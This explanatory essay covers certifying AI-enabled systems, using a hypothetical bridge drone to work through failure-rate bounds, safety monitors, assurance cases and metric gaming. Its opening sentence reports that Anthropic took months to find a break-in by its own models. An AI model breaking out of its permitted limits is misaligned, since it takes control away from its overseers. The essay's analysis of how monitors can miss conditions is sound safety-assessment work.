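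Companies such as Waymo and Anthropic often decide for themselves whether their AI products are ready for release. The effects of these decisions are easier to check for cars, because other people notice crashes and often report them, whereas Anthropic took months to find one of the break-ins by its models.

### A worked decision

Suppose the highways authority is reviewing a later version of the bridge drone. The company has made about 3,000 representative flights in the conditions expected in 92% of inspections, without a serious failure such as hitting a pier or landing on the carriageway. By the rule of three, the serious failure rate in those conditions is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The other 8% of inspections would take place in rain or fog, and nobody has flown the drone in either.

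The overall failure rate F can be no higher than:

$$F\;\le\;c\,f+(1-c)\,g$$

Here c is the share of inspections in covered conditions, f is the upper limit on the failure rate there, and g is the highest possible failure rate in all other conditions. Without evidence about rain and fog, nobody can rule out that the drone fails every time in them, so g must be 1. The overall limit is therefore 0.92 × 0.1% plus 8%, or about 8.1%.

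The authority has three main choices if it wants to approve the drone:

| Decision | Highest failure rate | Inspections given up |
|---|---|---|
| Approve for all conditions | 8.1% | None |
| Approve for covered conditions only | 0.1% | 8% |
| Approve for all conditions, with a monitor that safely stops 95% of flights in uncovered ones | 0.5% | 7.6% |

Now suppose that in the covered conditions, the company's assessor warns of every flight that will end early, and the operators act on the warnings. At best, this lowers f from 0.1% to zero. The overall limit then falls only from about 8.1% to 8%, because almost all of it comes from conditions in which neither the drone nor the assessor has a record. A good predictability score can't make up for missing coverage, since it describes only the conditions in which someone measured it.

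More tests could bring the limit down to 0.5% without a monitor or a restriction, but they would have to cover 99.6% of expected inspections with the same low failure rate. It's usually cheaper to stop the drone from flying in conditions the tests don't cover.

The authority could reasonably object that 8.1% is far too pessimistic, because a drone that flies well in dry air probably won't crash every time it rains. If the engineers could show that the drone fails on at most a tenth of rainy and foggy flights, the limit would fall to about 0.9%. They would need evidence for that fraction, perhaps from a simulator checked against real flights in light rain. The 8.1% shows how much of the decision depends on something nobody has tested, and is not a forecast.

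### What the monitor's 95% depends on

The monitor lowers the limit from 8.1% to 0.5%, so most of the case for approval depends on it. The company would need 59 trials without a miss, or 93 trials with one miss, to show with 95% confidence that the monitor stops at least 95% of flights in uncovered conditions.

These trials have to include all the conditions the monitor is supposed to recognise. Suppose 6% of inspections are in rain and 2% are in fog, and the monitor uses a rain sensor. If the company runs all its trials in rain, the monitor could pass and still miss every foggy flight. The limit would then be about 2.4%, nearly five times what the authority thought it had approved.

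The drone also has to land safely. If the monitor detects 98% of the flights and the drone lands safely on 97% of those, the combined success rate is about 95%. A test that counts only alarms would give 98%. If false alarms also stop 2% of flights in good conditions, the authority loses nearly two more inspections in every 100.

A restriction to covered conditions is much safer than a monitor only if someone reliably recognises the conditions. The 0.1% in the table applies only if operators never make a mistake. If operators using a weather forecast cancel 95% of the flights that would meet rain or fog, the highest failure rate among the flights they make is about 0.5%, the same as with the monitor.

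The authority could use both the forecast and the monitor. If each misses 5% of the bad flights, independently of the other, the limit falls to about 0.12%. Their misses are more likely to be independent if the monitor has its own rain and fog sensors than if it uses the same weather service as the operators.

All of these calculations also assume that covered conditions account for 92% of inspections. In a wet year, that share might be only 85%. The limit with the monitor would then rise from 0.5% to about 0.8%, while the limit with a perfectly enforced restriction would stay at 0.1%, although the drone would be grounded more often. An authority that isn't sure how people will use a system therefore has an extra reason to prefer a restriction it can enforce.

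### A score, a set of minimums or an argument

People who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about how to combine it. An official who oversees 200 projects may want a single score to see which ones need attention, but an average can hide a weakness in one area behind a strength in another. If predictability and coverage each count for half, a drone with 98 points for predictability and 60 for coverage gets 79, the same as a drone with 79 for each, even though the two need different decisions. Equal weighting also treats one point of predictability as worth one point of coverage, which nobody has a good reason to do.

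This objection doesn't apply to the formula for F, which also produces a single number, because everything in it is measured in failures per flight. Coverage determines the weight of each failure rate, and predictability counts only to the extent that someone uses a warning to prevent a failure.

Browne and Bailey prefer separate minimums, so that strong alignment can't compensate for poor data. They describe a low score on alignment or confidence as a possible "show-stopper". Separate minimums are safer than an average, but they don't limit the overall risk. Suppose the authority requires at least 90% coverage and a failure rate of at most 0.1% in covered conditions. The drone meets both requirements, yet without a restriction or monitor its overall failure rate could still be as high as 8.1%. The authority would have to derive the minimums from the total risk it can accept.

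Separate checks can also miss the same weakness. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that passes a security test and a safety review. The security testers look for familiar software flaws, and the safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group considers that someone could put up a specially printed patch that makes the robot's vision system misread the scene, causing the robot to steer dangerously.

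Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, want developers to write an assurance case instead. It starts from the claim that the system will achieve its intended results within its defined scope without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Each part of the argument needs evidence. For the bridge drone, the company would argue that flight tests support its safety in dry conditions, that the forecast and the monitor keep it out of rain and fog, and that the two don't share a sensor. A reviewer who doubts the last point can ask for the wiring diagram.

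This way of combining evidence handles the drone's problem best, because the developer has to explain in the argument what happens in the untested 8%. Its weakness is that someone has to judge whether the argument is good enough. Kapusta and colleagues define a system as assured when the relevant people have sufficient confidence in the claim and have accepted the case for it. Two panels could read the same case and reach opposite decisions, and a developer who writes well may persuade a panel to approve a system it should have rejected. Kapusta and colleagues also expect clear requirements to speed up approval, but a long argument takes time to check.

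Fixed criteria and assurance cases overlap. Browne and Bailey would let commanders deploy a system that only partly meets one criterion if the need is urgent and someone has dealt with the shortfall. Showing that these conditions are met requires an argument. An assurance case can also contain fixed limits. For example, the authority could refuse any case in which the highest failure rate is above 0.5%, and leave the panel to judge whether the evidence for that number is sound. Combining fixed limits with judgment seems better than relying on either alone.

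### When the measure becomes the target

Any pass mark gives developers a reason to improve their score instead of the system. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Even an honest team with a deadline will work on whatever the reviewers will measure.

A predictability score can be easy to raise by adding tests that the system will predictably fail. Suppose the drone's assessor has an AUROC of 0.60 on 400 flights, 20 of which failed, so it barely distinguishes failures from successes. The company then flies the drone 100 more times in a storm. The drone fails every time, and the assessor gives each of these flights a lower chance of success than any of the earlier ones. The AUROC rises to 0.93. The storm flights are real tests and may improve the drone's coverage, but the assessor is no better at predicting failures on an ordinary day.

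Coverage is subject to the same kind of pressure, because the company can reach 100% sooner by leaving the hardest condition off its list of factors. If there is a limit on serious failures, the company can start describing a hard landing on the verge as a planned one.

Reviewers can make this harder by fixing the list of conditions and the definition of a failure before the tests begin, and by asking for results in each condition as well as the total. The separate results would show that the assessor's AUROC on ordinary days was still 0.60. Reviewers can also keep some test conditions secret, though a developer who has been through several reviews may learn to guess them.

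Another difficulty with task-based certification is that the guidebook expects standards to evolve along with the technology and the test methods. Standards may need to change when a test becomes too easy or turns out to measure the wrong thing, but reviewers should question a pass mark that falls from 99% to 97% in the same month that a system scores 98%.

The strongest check is how a system performs after approval, provided that someone records it. Suppose the authority approves the drone with a limit of 0.5% and then counts 12 serious failures in the next 1,000 flights. If the true rate were 0.5%, 12 or more failures would occur less than 1% of the time. Either the drone has changed, people are using it in conditions nobody expected, or the evidence was weaker than it looked. A repository of failures and near misses, like the one the Senate committee proposes, would let reviewers make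 this comparison for many systems and learn which of their measures had predicted performance after approval.
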